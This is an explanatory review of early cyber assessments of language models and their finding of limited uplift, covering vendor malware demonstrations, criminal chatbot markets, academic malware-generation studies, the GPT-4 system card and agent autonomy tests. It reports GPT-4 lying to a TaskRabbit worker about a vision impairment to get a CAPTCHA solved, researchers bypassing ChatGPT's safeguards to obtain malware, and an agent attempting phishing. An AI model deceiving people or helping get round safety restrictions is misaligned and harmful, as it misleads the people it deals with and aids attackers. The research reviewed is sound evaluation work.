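# The first cyber assessments of language models, 2023 to mid-2024, and their finding of limited uplift

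## What the first assessors were trying to measure

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, which lets it answer questions and write prose and software. OpenAI, an American AI company, released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022, and followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both could explain software flaws and write working code, and security specialists soon asked how much they would help someone break into a computer. Between then and mid-2024, AI developers, universities, security companies and governments tried to measure this. Most concluded that the models helped only slightly, making deceptive emails easier to write and code easier to understand but adding little to the tools attackers already had.

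"Low-uplift consensus" is a label for that run of similar answers. The assessors never wrote a joint statement. They worked separately and used different tests, and several of them measured different things. How much their agreement means depends on what each one measured, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how break-ins work.

### The stages of an intrusion

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin applied the military term "kill chain" to intrusions. They counted seven stages, from researching the target to stealing its data, and pointed out that an intruder has to complete them all, so a defender who blocks one stops the attack. The US standards agency's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (NIST, 2008) divides the work a little differently and adds a loop, in which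 each machine a tester gets into reveals more of the network and the search begins again from there. Five stages are enough to follow the early assessments. The demands in the right-hand column are rough and vary with the target.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What it mostly demands |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collects names, addresses and software versions, and scans for machines that answer | Persistence, plus enough knowledge to run standard scanners |
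| Finding a vulnerability | Checks that software against public lists of flaws, or hunts for a new flaw | Knowledge for a published flaw; skill and long persistence for a new one |
| Exploiting it | Runs or writes code (an exploit) that turns the flaw into access | Skill, unless someone has already published a working exploit |
| Gaining higher privileges | Turns an ordinary user's access into an administrator's, and moves on to other machines | Broad knowledge of operating systems, and persistence through failed attempts |
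| Acting on the goal | Finds and copies data, or disrupts the system, while avoiding detection | Skill in staying hidden, and judgement about what is worth taking |

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that ask for a password or carry a harmful attachment, and it can save an attacker from having to find a software flaw. It depends more on persuasion than on technical skill, which is one reason fluent chatbots first raised concern about phishing.

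The hard stages of an attack require far more skill than the easy ones. For scanning, NIST asks for general knowledge of networks and the ability to use the tools. For a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, it asks for extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of exploits, and techniques for evading detection. The hard stages also take longer. According to the twelve security professionals interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), a broad automated sweep for known flaws takes one person two to four days, and a penetration test takes one or two people five to ten days. A red-team exercise, in which testers covertly imitate a real attacker, takes three or four people thirty days or more. (AI companies use "red teamer" more loosely, for an expert who probes a model for dangerous or unwanted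 behaviour.) Finding a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, can take an expert months, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). A one-day, a vulnerability that is public but still unpatched on some systems, demands much less. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, name vulnerability research, exploit writing and sophisticated social engineering as the stages that have restricted complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

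### Uplift, and the baseline it depends on

Uplift is the gain in an attacker's success, speed or scale from using an AI model, over what the attacker could do without it. For success, it is a difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success with AI and ordinary tools) − P(success with ordinary tools)

Suppose 200 computing students each get one day to break into a practice server. All of them have a search engine and the usual free hacking tools, and a random half also have a chatbot. Ten of the 100 students without the chatbot succeed, as do 14 of the 100 with it. The uplift is the difference in success rates, 14% − 10% = 4 percentage points.

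With 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval around those four points runs from about −5 to +13, so the result is consistent with a chatbot that gives no help and with one that doubles the success rate. Detecting a true gain of four points reliably would take roughly a thousand students in each group. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They want anyone who claims safety to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

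Some researchers define uplift as a ratio instead of the difference used in the formula above. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with AI by performance without it, which gives 1.4 for the students, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same with the expected probability that an attack succeeds. The choice matters most when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is a ratio of five but a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues read as a warning that the model has turned an incapable person into a viable attacker.

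Neither version measures speed unless the test has a deadline. Even then, an expert who finishes in one day with a model's help instead of three shows no uplift in a week-long test. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster or more numerous.

The kill chain complicates the calculation further. An attacker might have chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of getting through the five stages. If the stages are independent and the attacker tries each one once, the whole attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. A model that made reconnaissance certain to succeed would raise that to 4%, while one that raised the chance of a working exploit from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise it to 10.8%. Real attackers retry, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model can help greatly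 with one stage and barely change the outcome. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) accordingly assesses the added risk from AI one stage at a time.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline, which is whatever the assessor compares the AI-assisted attacker with. Suppose another 100 students have neither a search engine nor hacking tools, and two of them succeed. Comparing the chatbot group with these students gives an uplift of twelve points, but eight of the twelve come from the search engine and the tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built their framework on this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked what "marginal risk" open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, add beyond the risk from web search, existing software or closed models. They checked seven earlier studies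 of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for vulnerabilities as their cybersecurity example and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free penetration-testing toolkit. Defenders could use the new models too. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and said that malware needed a separate analysis. They based their judgment on the quality of existing tools and the lack of known misuse, and did not measure what people could do with the new models.

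Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill. Professionals might break into the students' practice server 90 times in 100 without a chatbot and 91 times with one, an uplift of one point, because they had little left to gain. On a much harder target, the students might score zero with or without the chatbot while the professionals went from 20 to 35. A smaller relative gain can also have larger practical consequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues this about biological weapons. States may gain less in relative terms than weaker groups, but a modest gain may matter more because states have the staff and laboratories to use it. Later safety policies tried to define these terms in advance. One developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is whether a model gives material uplift, beyond public research and tools, to someone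 with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations.

### Knowing, doing and helping

Assessments in 2023 and 2024 often did not distinguish between a model's knowledge of hacking, its ability to hack on its own, and how much it helps a person hack, though each needs a different kind of test.

Question-and-answer tests measure knowledge. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) lists several sets of security questions, including SecEval, with more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and CyberMetric, with 10,000. GPT-4 wrote the questions for another set, SecQA, from a textbook. Such tests are cheap and quick to repeat, but a model that can define a class of flaw may be unable to find one in a real program, and the textbook was already available without the model. Red teaming, which OpenAI drew on for its GPT-4 system card, goes further because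 an expert chooses the questions and judges the replies. But Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the exercise usually ends once harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

To see what a model can do alone, testers turn it into an agent, which runs commands and reads the results in a loop. The software that supplies the loop, the tools and any memory is called the scaffold. In the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, the scaffold gave the model a description of the challenge, ran one command at a time, returned the output, and stopped once the model had solved the challenge or used 30 commands. The usual task is a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which solving the problem reveals a hidden string, the flag. Finding the flag proves success, so a computer can mark the exercise.

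CTFs are narrow, though. The professionals whom Happe and Cito interviewed valued them for learning but said each task focused on a particular vulnerability, and specialists in fields such as industrial control systems found them introductory and shallow. A real company network has many machines, and an intruder has to find out which one has the flaw. A cyber range, a simulated network where testers can safely try a multi-step attack, is more realistic. A full penetration test is more realistic still, but it takes much more expert time.

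A low score from an agent is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities through better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Solving a challenge proves that a model can do so under the test conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different scaffold or more attempts.

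Measuring how much a model helps a person calls for an uplift trial, in which people attempt the same task with and without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also running the model alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. Trials are slow and need many volunteers, and in cybersecurity they came late. Without them, assessors inferred uplift from the other tests. This can overstate uplift, since an agent that solves a CTF may have done only what a free scanner could do, and it can also understate uplift, since an agent that fails because of one mistyped command might still have helped a person who could spot the mistake.

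### The models of the time

The models used most in this early research were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In their review of more than 300 papers, Zhang and colleagues counted 86 uses of GPT-3.5 and 56 of GPT-4, followed by 38 of Meta's Llama models. Assessors who seemed to corroborate one another had therefore often tested the same two OpenAI models.

Most people used language models in a chat window. The user typed a question, read the reply, ran any suggested command on their own machine and pasted the result back. At launch the chatbot could not reach a network, look up a newly published flaw or check whether its code ran, unless a researcher built software to connect it. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, held only several thousand tokens, or word fragments, and the output of a large network scan could fill it.

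da Silva and Westphall (2024), in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, picked out loss of context as a main weakness of these models. Answers got worse as a conversation went on, even in models with large windows. They also described hallucination, the invention of content with no basis in fact, which in this work can mean a command that does not exist. Both faults do little harm to a single answer about a single flaw. They do a great deal over a week of dependent steps, where one invented detail sends everything after it astray. The commercial models also refused some requests, so a poor result could reflect a safety filter and not a lack of ability.

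### The cases by date

- **December 2022 to January 2023:** security companies examine whether ChatGPT can write malware.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card, its account of the model's risks.
- **August 2023:** academic groups publish penetration-testing assistants built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
- **From August 2023:** researchers try ChatGPT, and then GPT-4, on capture-the-flag challenges.
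- **January 2024:** the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts the effect of AI on the cyber threat over the next two years.
- **February 2024:** OpenAI and Microsoft describe how state-linked hackers had used OpenAI's models.
- **March to May 2024:** Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute publish tests of newer models.
- **April 2024:** researchers at the University of Illinois report on GPT-4 agents and one-day vulnerabilities, and a dispute follows.
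- **July 2024:** Meta publishes a trial in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without a language model.

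## Claims that chatbots could write malware

About three weeks after ChatGPT's release, security companies began to publish evidence that it could write malware, which is software that steals data, spies on people or damages their systems. These companies sell protection against malware, so they had the skill to test the chatbot but also a reason to make the results sound alarming. By August 2023 they had built several demonstrations, found criminals experimenting with ChatGPT, and warned of chatbots sold for use in crime. Two academic studies from the same period measured what the models could build.

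### Check Point's demonstration and the first forum posts

In December 2022, three researchers at the security company Check Point staged an attack without writing any of the code themselves (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022, *OpwnAI*). They used ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI model that turns English into code, to produce a phishing email, a spreadsheet containing malicious code, and a program that gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. They then joined the pieces and ran the result as a demonstration.

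They wrote that the AIs had done the hard work, but by their own account they themselves chose the type of attack, knew which pieces it needed, asked for better versions when the first ones were too simple, and decided when the code was good enough. Someone who had never seen such an attack would not have known what to ask for. They also acknowledged that simple defences would stop the whole sequence.

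Three weeks later the company reported on what criminals were doing. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described three posts from underground forums, all from late December 2022:

- One poster shared a program, made with ChatGPT, that searched a computer for 12 common file types and sent copies to a server. Check Point confirmed that it was a working but basic data stealer.
- A second, known as USDoD, posted an encryption tool and called it the first script he had ever written. Someone could have turned it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but only after fixing errors in the code.
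- The third showed code for a criminal marketplace. The published piece looked up cryptocurrency prices.

Check Point called the tools "pretty basic" and named no victims. Its examples only partly support its claim that many of the criminals using OpenAI's models had no development skills. The first poster was technically capable, had already shared other attack scripts, and seemed to be teaching less skilled readers. USDoD fits the description better because he had little programming ability, but that had not stopped him from selling stolen databases and access to compromised companies.

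In *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier judged that the code "isn't that good" but expected it to improve. He thought the code mattered because it gave new capabilities to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools.

### Malware that requests its code from a model

Later in January, Shimony and Tsarfati (2023), two researchers at the security company CyberArk, made a stronger claim in *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware*. They wrote that ChatGPT could easily be used to create polymorphic malware, which changes its code from one copy to the next so that products looking for a known pattern do not recognise it. They also wrote that this malware would evade security products "with very little effort or investment by the adversary". They proposed a program that contained little malicious code of its own and requested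 more from the model while running.

CyberArk's experts needed weeks to build their proof of concept, according to ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT*. Shimony and Tsarfati noted that the chatbot could not test its own code, so the malware's developers had to make sure that it worked. They also had to design the program, run a server to control it and build a system for checking the model's output. Shimony told ITPro that most anti-malware products did not recognize the malware, but the original post gave no detection rates that others could check and reported no real attack. In April the pair presented a follow-up named ChatyCaty at a security conference, and the abstract of HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023) said that ChatGPT would eliminate the high cost of developing polymorphic malware.

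In March 2023 HYAS, another security company, demonstrated a similar design called BlackMamba, a keylogger, which is a program that records what a person types. The CyberWire's *Proof-of-concept* explained that the program looked harmless until it ran, when it requested a new version of the keylogging code from OpenAI's service each time. HYAS's researchers had built the rest of the program. Dark Reading covered it under the headline *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), referring to endpoint detection and response, software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour. The article itself described a laboratory proof of concept with the potential to lead to undetectable malware.

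Unlike a conventional program, these designs depend on an outside company's service, so they stop working if the company closes the account or the model returns faulty code. An attacker who already has a working keylogger takes on those risks and gains only variation between copies.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

In the summer of 2023, attention moved to chatbots that criminals were selling to one another. *Hype vs. Reality*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro, gives the best account of the market. A seller announced WormGPT on the site Hack Forums in March and released it in June, at €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. He said it was a custom system without OpenAI's restrictions, and told the journalist Brian Krebs in an interview that he had trained GPT-J 6B, a freely available model.

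Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model mentioned on that forum. But its base model had only six billion parameters, or weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. Buyers were probably paying more for the lack of restrictions than for the model's skill. The seller closed the project in August and blamed media attention. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, by the British security company Sophos, quotes his closing statement, in which he conceded that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT itself. Some forum users called WormGPT a scam. Sophos could not establish whether it had helped in any real attack.

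There is less evidence for FraudGPT. In August 2023, Vumetric's *Cybercriminals train AI chatbots for phishing, malware attacks* reported on an investigation by the security company SlashNext into the seller, known as CanadianKingpin12. It said he provided chatbots trained for malicious purposes, from phishing to creating malware. Sancho and Ciancaglini found similar offers on a Telegram channel, which listed FraudGPT at $90 a month, DarkBARD at $100, DarkBERT at $110 and a lifetime subscription to DarkGPT at $200. By August, all four had disappeared from the channel.

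They found no concrete proof that any of the four worked. For FraudGPT, they saw only advertisements and the seller's demonstration videos. They also doubted that one group could have paid for and trained four models, since training just one would take a dedicated team months. They guessed that the products passed customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. If that is right, the sellers were reselling access to existing models, and the reports that criminals had trained their own were wrong.

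### Two academic studies of what the models could build

The demonstrations had shown that specialists could get malicious code from a model, but nobody had counted how often the code worked. Botacin's *GPThreats-3* did so for GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, using more than 20,000 automated queries.

Botacin first asked GPT-3 for complete malware. It tended to reply with prose about malware, and when asked specifically for code, it produced fragments that each did one small thing. It did better when asked for components. Botacin picked ten common malware behaviours and made 100 attempts at each. For each behaviour, between 60% and 99% of the attempts compiled into a program that could run, but only 10% to 90% worked as intended. Simpler components generally did better. No component worked on the first attempt, but each worked within five.

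An automated system then assembled all ten into a working sample in 67 seconds, not counting the time Botacin had spent planning the malware, writing its core and programming corrections for the model's recurring mistakes. GPT-3 could join at most five of the components itself. Botacin concluded that the model could help less skilled attackers more than advanced ones, but suggested that skilled attackers might have to build the tools first and pass them on.

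Botacin also combined different versions of the components to produce 4,820 working variants and sent them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. Between 4 and 55 engines flagged each variant. The submissions took 14 days, and the engines detected later variants more often because antivirus makers had updated their engines in the meantime.

In May 2023, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues tested newer systems for their paper *An Attacker's Dream?* (2023). They tried to build seven kinds of malware and two attack tools, the longest about 400 lines. They used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), a related OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, and Auto-GPT, an early agent that breaks a goal into steps and prompts the model on its own.

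| System | Programs for which it supplied code | Average time people spent debugging | Detection by five antivirus products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, without attempts to bypass its safeguards | 6 of 9 | 42 minutes | 29% |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 of 9 | 25 minutes | 22% |
| Auto-GPT, given a general goal | 0 of 9 | – | – |
| Auto-GPT, given detailed specifications | 9 of 9 | 30 minutes | 27% |

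The debugging and detection figures for ChatGPT cover all nine programs, because the researchers got the other three by bypassing its safeguards. The debugging times can't be compared fairly between systems, because the same developers worked on ChatGPT's code first and text-davinci-003's last, and they learned as they went. But they made every program work within 90 minutes, and one program needed no repairs. These results are better evidence of capability than Botacin's, because the newer models wrote whole programs of modest size.

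Auto-GPT's two results are the most relevant to uplift. Given only a general goal, such as writing ransomware, it produced nothing usable in nine attempts. It produced code for all nine programs once the researchers specified what each should do. Auto-GPT could write the code, but someone still had to design the program. In mid-2023 a complete beginner would probably have got stuck on the design, and again when the code failed to run.

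On average, only 13% of the engines on VirusTotal flagged the programs, and a leading EDR product detected none of them. Asking the models to disguise the code mostly made detection more likely. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the low detection rates, because Pa Pa and colleagues did not test new human-written malware, and antivirus products often miss new files whoever wrote them. Botacin scanned three older malware families, and 27 to 52 of 70 engines flagged them, but vendors already knew those families.

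### Doubt on the forums, and interests on both sides

If models were giving criminals a large advantage, some criminals should have been discussing it with each other. Sophos searched four criminal forums in 2023 and found surprisingly little discussion of AI. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. Many users thought ChatGPT was overrated or unsuitable for malware. Others worried that security products would detect AI-written code, or that the police could read their questions.

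Attitudes varied with skill. On Exploit and XSS, two Russian-language forums used by more professional criminals, people mostly discussed what AI might do in the future. Users of the less selective Breach Forums and Hackforums shared actual code, including keyloggers and data stealers, but Sophos saw nothing novel or sophisticated in it. Unskilled users often failed to get past the chatbot's restrictions or could not understand the errors in the code they received. Some people did find the models useful for ordinary programming, such as converting code between programming languages.

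Sophos warned that the posts might not represent criminals in general. People who use a tool successfully in attacks also have good reason to keep quiet about it, and this bias is difficult to correct in forum research. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the market and attitudes within it than about secret use. Others looking at the same period reached a similar view. In August 2023, Vumetric's *Add 'writing malware' to the list of things* reported that Trend Micro and Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had both found that criminals were interested in generative AI but made limited use of it.

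Trend Micro's report is less consistent than that summary suggests. Sancho and Ciancaglini denied that AI had disrupted the criminal underground, yet they also wrote that it had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal and that people could now create malware without knowing how to code. Their forum evidence shows developers writing snippets faster and spammers drafting messages, but not novices producing working malware, which Sophos found novices struggling to do.

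Vendors' commercial interests may explain some of the mixed messages. HYAS followed BlackMamba with a second demonstration, EyeSpy, and the press release introducing it also praised the company's own protection platform (HYAS, 2023). In a statement covered by SecurityBrief UK, Trend Micro promoted its products and warned that WormGPT and FraudGPT were making hackers more productive, although its own researchers had found no proof that FraudGPT worked.

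Sceptical reports can serve a vendor too, because they bring publicity and suggest to customers that existing products are still enough. On 28 November 2023 Sophos published its forum study and a report on how scammers could use AI to commit fraud on a massive scale, announcing both in *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023). A commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, but it is a reason to give more weight to counts and tests than to a report's description of the threat, whether sceptical or alarming.

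### Why working code is weak evidence of uplift

Nearly all the demonstrations tested whether a model could produce malicious code that runs. But malware was already on sale, including in marketplaces on the forums that Sophos studied, so attackers had a high baseline without a model. The first poster Check Point described was already sharing pirated copies of SpyNote, an Android spying program that did far more than the data stealer he made with ChatGPT.

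Suppose a would-be extortionist has a 90% chance of obtaining working ransomware without AI, by buying or copying it, and a 10% chance of completing the rest of the attack. The attack succeeds 9% of the time. A chatbot that always supplied working ransomware would raise this to 10%, an uplift of one percentage point. For a person with no money or contacts, who had a 10% chance of obtaining ransomware and the same 10% chance of completing the rest, the chatbot would raise success from 1% to 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it is more important to test novices, whom the 2023 studies did not recruit.

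"Everything else" is a large part of the work. Pa Pa and colleagues, who were more worried by their results than most researchers, noted that a ransomware gang also has to run reliable servers, negotiate with victims and collect money without leaving a trail. They thought these jobs could keep people out of the business for now, though AI might eventually help with them.

Working code is better evidence of gains in speed and volume. Botacin's thousands of variants could help an attacker because defenders need time to catch up with each new version. The 2023 studies did not measure these gains either, because nobody timed the same people working without a model.

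### The record after 2023

About eight months after its first study of the forums, Trend Micro's *Back to the Hype* reported that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models and were instead trying to get around the restrictions on existing ones. They were also adopting AI more slowly than legitimate businesses. PYMNTS's *Criminals' Adoption of AI Remains Cautious, Report Finds* quoted Trend Micro as saying that criminals used AI mainly to develop malware and make scams more persuasive. But they kept to simple applications and were not building advanced AI-driven malware.

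Sellers kept using the brand names after the original products were gone. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype*, a later update, reported that criminal shops were selling three versions of WormGPT without explaining how they differed, and that these may have had no connection to the original. It also said that DarkBERT, which CanadianKingpin12 had offered, had looked like a scam at the time.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, published in June 2024 by CETaS, a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no noticeable rise in detections of new kinds of malware since GPT-4's release in March 2023. This counts against the early predictions of a flood of malware. It is weaker evidence about how many criminals were using models, because AI-written code is not labelled as such, and a count of new kinds misses developers who use models to write familiar malware faster.

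Researchers also kept testing malware that calls a model while running. In *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, Netskope, another security vendor, confirmed that it could build GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 into malware and get malicious code from them. The code was "functionally ineffective", which Netskope's researchers regarded as an obstacle to malware that operates on its own. CyberArk's researchers had left the same problem to the malware's developers in January 2023. Netskope's work strengthens the case that the design is possible but casts doubt on the claim that it takes very little effort. Its result applies to two models from the period of the original claims, and a newer model that wrote more reliable code would remove the obstacle.

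## The GPT-4 system card of March 2023

OpenAI assessed GPT-4 while security companies were publishing their demonstrations, and released the results with the model in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which also describes OpenAI's safeguards, covers cybersecurity in about one page. It concludes that GPT-4 could help with phishing and explain some flaws in code, but did not improve on existing tools for the main technical steps of a break-in.

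### The testers and the versions they used

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and cybersecurity. OpenAI contracted security specialists for the cyber tests but did not say how many or how long they worked. It acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured people with higher education or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

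The experts worked with unfinished versions of the model. OpenAI had trained one, GPT-4-early, to follow instructions but had given it few safeguards. Others were forerunners of GPT-4-launch, the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A version with few safeguards is well suited to testing ability, but OpenAI did not say which version each cyber finding came from. The card also does not cover custom fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples that a user chooses.

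### Code, exploits and phishing

The security specialists tried to use GPT-4 to discover, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. It could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was small enough to fit in its context window, much as it could explain other code. It did poorly at building exploits for the vulnerabilities the specialists had identified.

The system card gives one cybersecurity example, in which the released version of GPT-4, told to act as an expert penetration tester, listed five weaknesses in a web program. They included an outdated way of protecting passwords and a database query that an attacker could tamper with. These are common kinds of mistakes, and OpenAI said it had cherry-picked the examples in the card. The model answered even though OpenAI had trained it to refuse malicious cyber requests. Programmers checking their own work would ask the same question, so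 refusals can do little to prevent this kind of help.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for most of the kill chain, including reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities and navigating a network. It was less effective than those tools for complex work such as identifying new vulnerabilities. OpenAI thought it might speed up some supporting tasks, such as going through logs or summarising the data collected in an attack.

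Other tests covered social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of machines. GPT-4 struggled to list suitable targets and to use recent information to make phishing messages more effective, but it drafted realistic messages when a tester gave it background facts about the target. One expert used it within an ordinary phishing workflow to write emails aimed at a particular company's employees.

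OpenAI attributed the model's limitations to hallucination and its limited context window, and both explanations fit the results. GPT-4 did well with material a tester gave it, such as a short program or a target's details, and badly when it had to supply the facts itself. The small window made it harder to find flaws in large programs, where a flaw may depend on two pieces of code that are far apart.

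Both problems were already getting smaller. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding inventions when answering from a supplied text. The context window also grew, from about 6,000 words in the pre-release version that one group of outside testers used to about 32,000 tokens in a version available in March 2023.

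### Lower costs for some steps of an attack

The card's overview was less reassuring. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's cyber capabilities were "not vastly superior to previous generations" of language models, but that the model continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack", for example through social engineering or by enhancing existing security tools.

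This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools, because a model may be a poor replacement for a tool and still help someone use it. Suppose a tester spends one hour running a scanner and five hours reading its output. A model that can't scan but halves the reading time would cut the job from six hours to three and a half. The card supports the direction of the trend but doesn't show its size, because OpenAI gave no figures for any such saving.

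### The Alignment Research Center's test

OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

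ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. In the test's best-known success, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for small paid jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Like the phishing drafts, this shows that GPT-4 could write a plausible message to a stranger. OpenAI did not say how much ARC's staff had arranged beforehand.

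ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which had a longer context window and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model itself and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

Later in 2023, ARC's evaluation team, which became the organisation METR, removed one of these limits. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents: two on the released GPT-4, one on a pre-release version and one on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each agent attempted each of 12 tasks once. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four of the easier tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

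None of the agents completed the phishing task, which was to obtain the university login of a student who had agreed to take part. In one attempt that Kinniment and colleagues described in detail, an agent built on the released GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, drafted an email with blanks still to fill in, and made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It then tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies, but a security check deterred it from the first, and it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the second company's page. It refused to continue ten times, and the human overseers overrode each refusal to test its ability.

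The run is good evidence that GPT-4 could not carry out a phishing attack alone in 2023, but a person working with it could have corrected most of these mistakes in minutes, including the mistake about who the target was.

Kinniment and colleagues also warned that better scaffolds or fine-tuning might produce stronger agents. They suggested that fine-tuning may explain why the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. But the agent with the released version also had a longer context window, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

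### Comparisons with hacking tools and search engines

OpenAI reported its cyber findings without success rates, the number of attempts or a control group. "Poorly" could mean that GPT-4 built one working exploit in five or none at all, so nobody could use the result to tell whether the next model had improved. Academic groups began counting failures in penetration tests a few months later. By 2025 OpenAI had introduced formal cyber-risk ratings, and its outside testers worked more systematically. Irregular, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, used a suite of challenges in areas such as evasion, network exploitation and vulnerability discovery, and combined numerical measures with expert judgement.

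The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem, as the card's section on weapons shows. Experts on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, and the answers were no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that this information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. It gave no sample size for this test either, but the test did compare GPT-4 with another way of doing the same research.

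For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with existing tools. This comparison shows whether an attacker should replace a scanner with GPT-4, but not whether the model would help a beginner who has the scanner and can't understand its output. Such a beginner might have gained as much from GPT-4 as the untrained users in the weapons section. OpenAI reported no test with beginners and no comparison with a search engine for its cyber tasks.

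The testers may also have left some of the model's ability unused. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described how a red teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and several other tools to find chemicals for sale that could substitute for a known drug. It described no similar attempt to connect GPT-4 to a scanner or a debugger (a program that shows what another program is doing as it runs).

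The finding about exploits is still credible because the testers were specialists who knew what to ask for, and because ARC's agents, which could run code, also failed at long technical tasks. But concluding more broadly that GPT-4 gave attackers little help would have required an uplift trial, and OpenAI did not report one.

### The first new vulnerabilities found by AI agents

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was worse than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities is easier to track over time, because software makers confirm and fix real flaws in public. The first prominent exceptions came in 2024, and two of them involved SQLite, a widely used database program. Team Atlanta found a flaw in it during an AI security competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. This inspired Google to look for a more serious flaw with its own AI agent, Big Sleep.

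The AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory-safety flaw in SQLite, and Google reported it to SQLite's developers in early October 2024. Such flaws let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2024), believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this kind in widely used software. ITPro pointed out that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw.

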